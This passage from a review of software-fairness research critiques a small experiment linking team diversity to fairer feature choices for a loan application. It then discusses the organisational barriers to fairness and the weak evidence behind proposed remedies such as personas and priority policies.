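| Combined score, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Promoting stories scored 1 or risky stories scored 4, out of 16 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The claim in the paper's title, that team diversity promotes software fairness, does not follow from these results. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs were better than the other pairs at rejecting risky stories but gave top priority to fewer of the stories that promoted fairness. Their lead in the combined score is 0.42 of a story. With 84 correct choices instead of 90, they would have been behind.

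The difference in mistakes is even less reliable. If every pair scored every story, the paper's other averages imply an average of 2.23 mistakes for the LGBTQ-diverse pairs and 2.21 for the others, which reverses the published order. The paper calls the published difference "not statistically significant", but the researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was too small.

Students were paired at random, but LGBTQ students may still have differed from the rest in gender, politics or the courses they had taken, and any of these could affect how they ranked the stories. The researchers collected several characteristics and chose sexual orientation after the task, because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. They had good reasons for not asking students about it beforehand, but choosing the characteristic afterwards makes a chance result more likely.

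The comparison also does not isolate the effect of differences between partners. A pair of two gay students would count as diverse, so the cause might instead be one person's experience of discrimination. No one built the software, so the study did not test whether the chosen stories would have produced fairer loans.

The most interesting result is that LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected more of the risky stories than the other pairs did, a gap of nearly one story in eight. People who have faced discrimination may recognise it sooner, or these pairs may have been more reluctant to give high scores. Their scores for the eight neutral stories would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the published results do not include them. The pairs' written reasons offer some support for the first explanation, since LGBTQ-diverse pairs explicitly mentioned inclusion and the others did not, although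 four of the other pairs declined to comment.

A larger experiment would be worthwhile. For now, a bank has many good reasons to hire a diverse team, but it should not expect a programmer from one minority group to know the circumstances of another, such as how recent immigrants pay their bills.

### No owner, no budget and no agreed definition

Fairness can lose in a company where nobody opposes it. The studies suggest three organisational reasons, although the evidence for each is uneven.

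Responsibility is often spread so widely that nobody has both the knowledge and the authority to act. When Boufaied and colleagues asked who interpreted fairness requirements, nine interviewees described technical or subject experts, seven described teams from several departments, and only four mentioned management. In the 2023 survey, 77 of the 117 respondents wanted data engineers involved in fairness during data preparation, 78 wanted machine-learning engineers involved during model building, and 81 wanted managers involved during monitoring. This division of labour is sensible, but somebody still has to follow the requirement through every stage. A data engineer at a bank who discovers that the records contain few immigrants can rebalance them, but usually cannot postpone the release or change the lending policy.

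Development teams spend money and time on what the client requests. Clients notice a missing feature or a late delivery immediately, while the people a program wrongly refuses have no contract with the developer and may never learn why they were refused. Boufaied and colleagues report that teams under pressure from clients dealt with fairness only if the client explicitly required it. Evidence about budgets is limited. The interviews include no spending figures, and only one interviewee named lack of time as an obstacle to applying fairness, though most ranked fairness below other goals.

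The missing definition of fairness is easier to see from outside a team than from within it. Only four of the 26 interviewees complained of unclear definitions or metrics, while twelve complained about data. But the interviewees gave three quite different kinds of definition, and people who have never compared their definitions may not realise that they disagree. One interviewee had noticed that fairness meant different things to different members of her team.

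These problems probably reinforce one another. A manager cannot estimate the cost of fairness until somebody defines it, and is unlikely to assign staff to work that has no budget. Some complaints about data may also reflect a lack of money. The Ecuadorian engineer's company had its own team to create and label data because the available data included too few women and dark-skinned people. A company without such a team would see the same shortage as a technical problem.

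Boufaied and colleagues conclude that weak practice is structural and industry-wide because they found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of experience or regions. With 26 people working across 23 countries, they could hardly have detected any. The six earlier studies they cite, in which fairness also came second to other goals, are a better reason to take the conclusion seriously.

### Remedies with and without tests

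Most of the proposed remedies are recommendations that nobody in these studies has tried out.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| User personas, which are descriptions of imaginary users | An experiment with software engineering students |
| A template for equality requirements | A trial with eleven engineers and analysts |
| More diverse teams | The comparison of 27 student pairs, which cannot show cause and effect |
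| Managers working closely with ethics experts | The opinion of 52 of the 117 survey respondents |
| Training in the difference between fairness and accuracy | Recommended only |
| A policy stating which goal wins when fairness conflicts with another | Recommended only |
| Central, up-to-date records of fairness requirements | Recommended only |

Some of the more direct evidence supports the use of personas. An earlier experiment by Ayoola and colleagues, on which Magalhães and colleagues based their design, examined whether personas and stakeholder maps change how students rank socially responsible and antisocial features. According to the paper's title, personas encouraged developers to give antisocial features lower priority. Unlike a change in team composition, a company can introduce personas quickly and without hiring anyone. But this experiment, like the study of team composition,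 measured how people ranked features rather than what happened to users.

Boufaied and colleagues, whose recommendations are more specific than most, want fairness experts to train all new staff and repeat the training periodically, with team leaders or the personnel department tracking who has completed it. This would probably help the interviewee who thought 80 per cent accuracy made a model fair, but it would do less for the data science manager, who understood fairness metrics well and still expected other features to take priority over fairness.

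A policy on priorities deals with the programmer's problem more directly. For example, a bank could decide before a project starts that a breach of its five-point limit blocks the release unless a named director signs an exception. The programmer would then not have to win the argument on the day of the deadline. The risk is that directors will sign every exception.

A company with many similar teams could test such a policy by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of them. It should compare the gaps between groups in the finished software rather than count fairness documents, because teams could learn to write the documents without making the software fairer.
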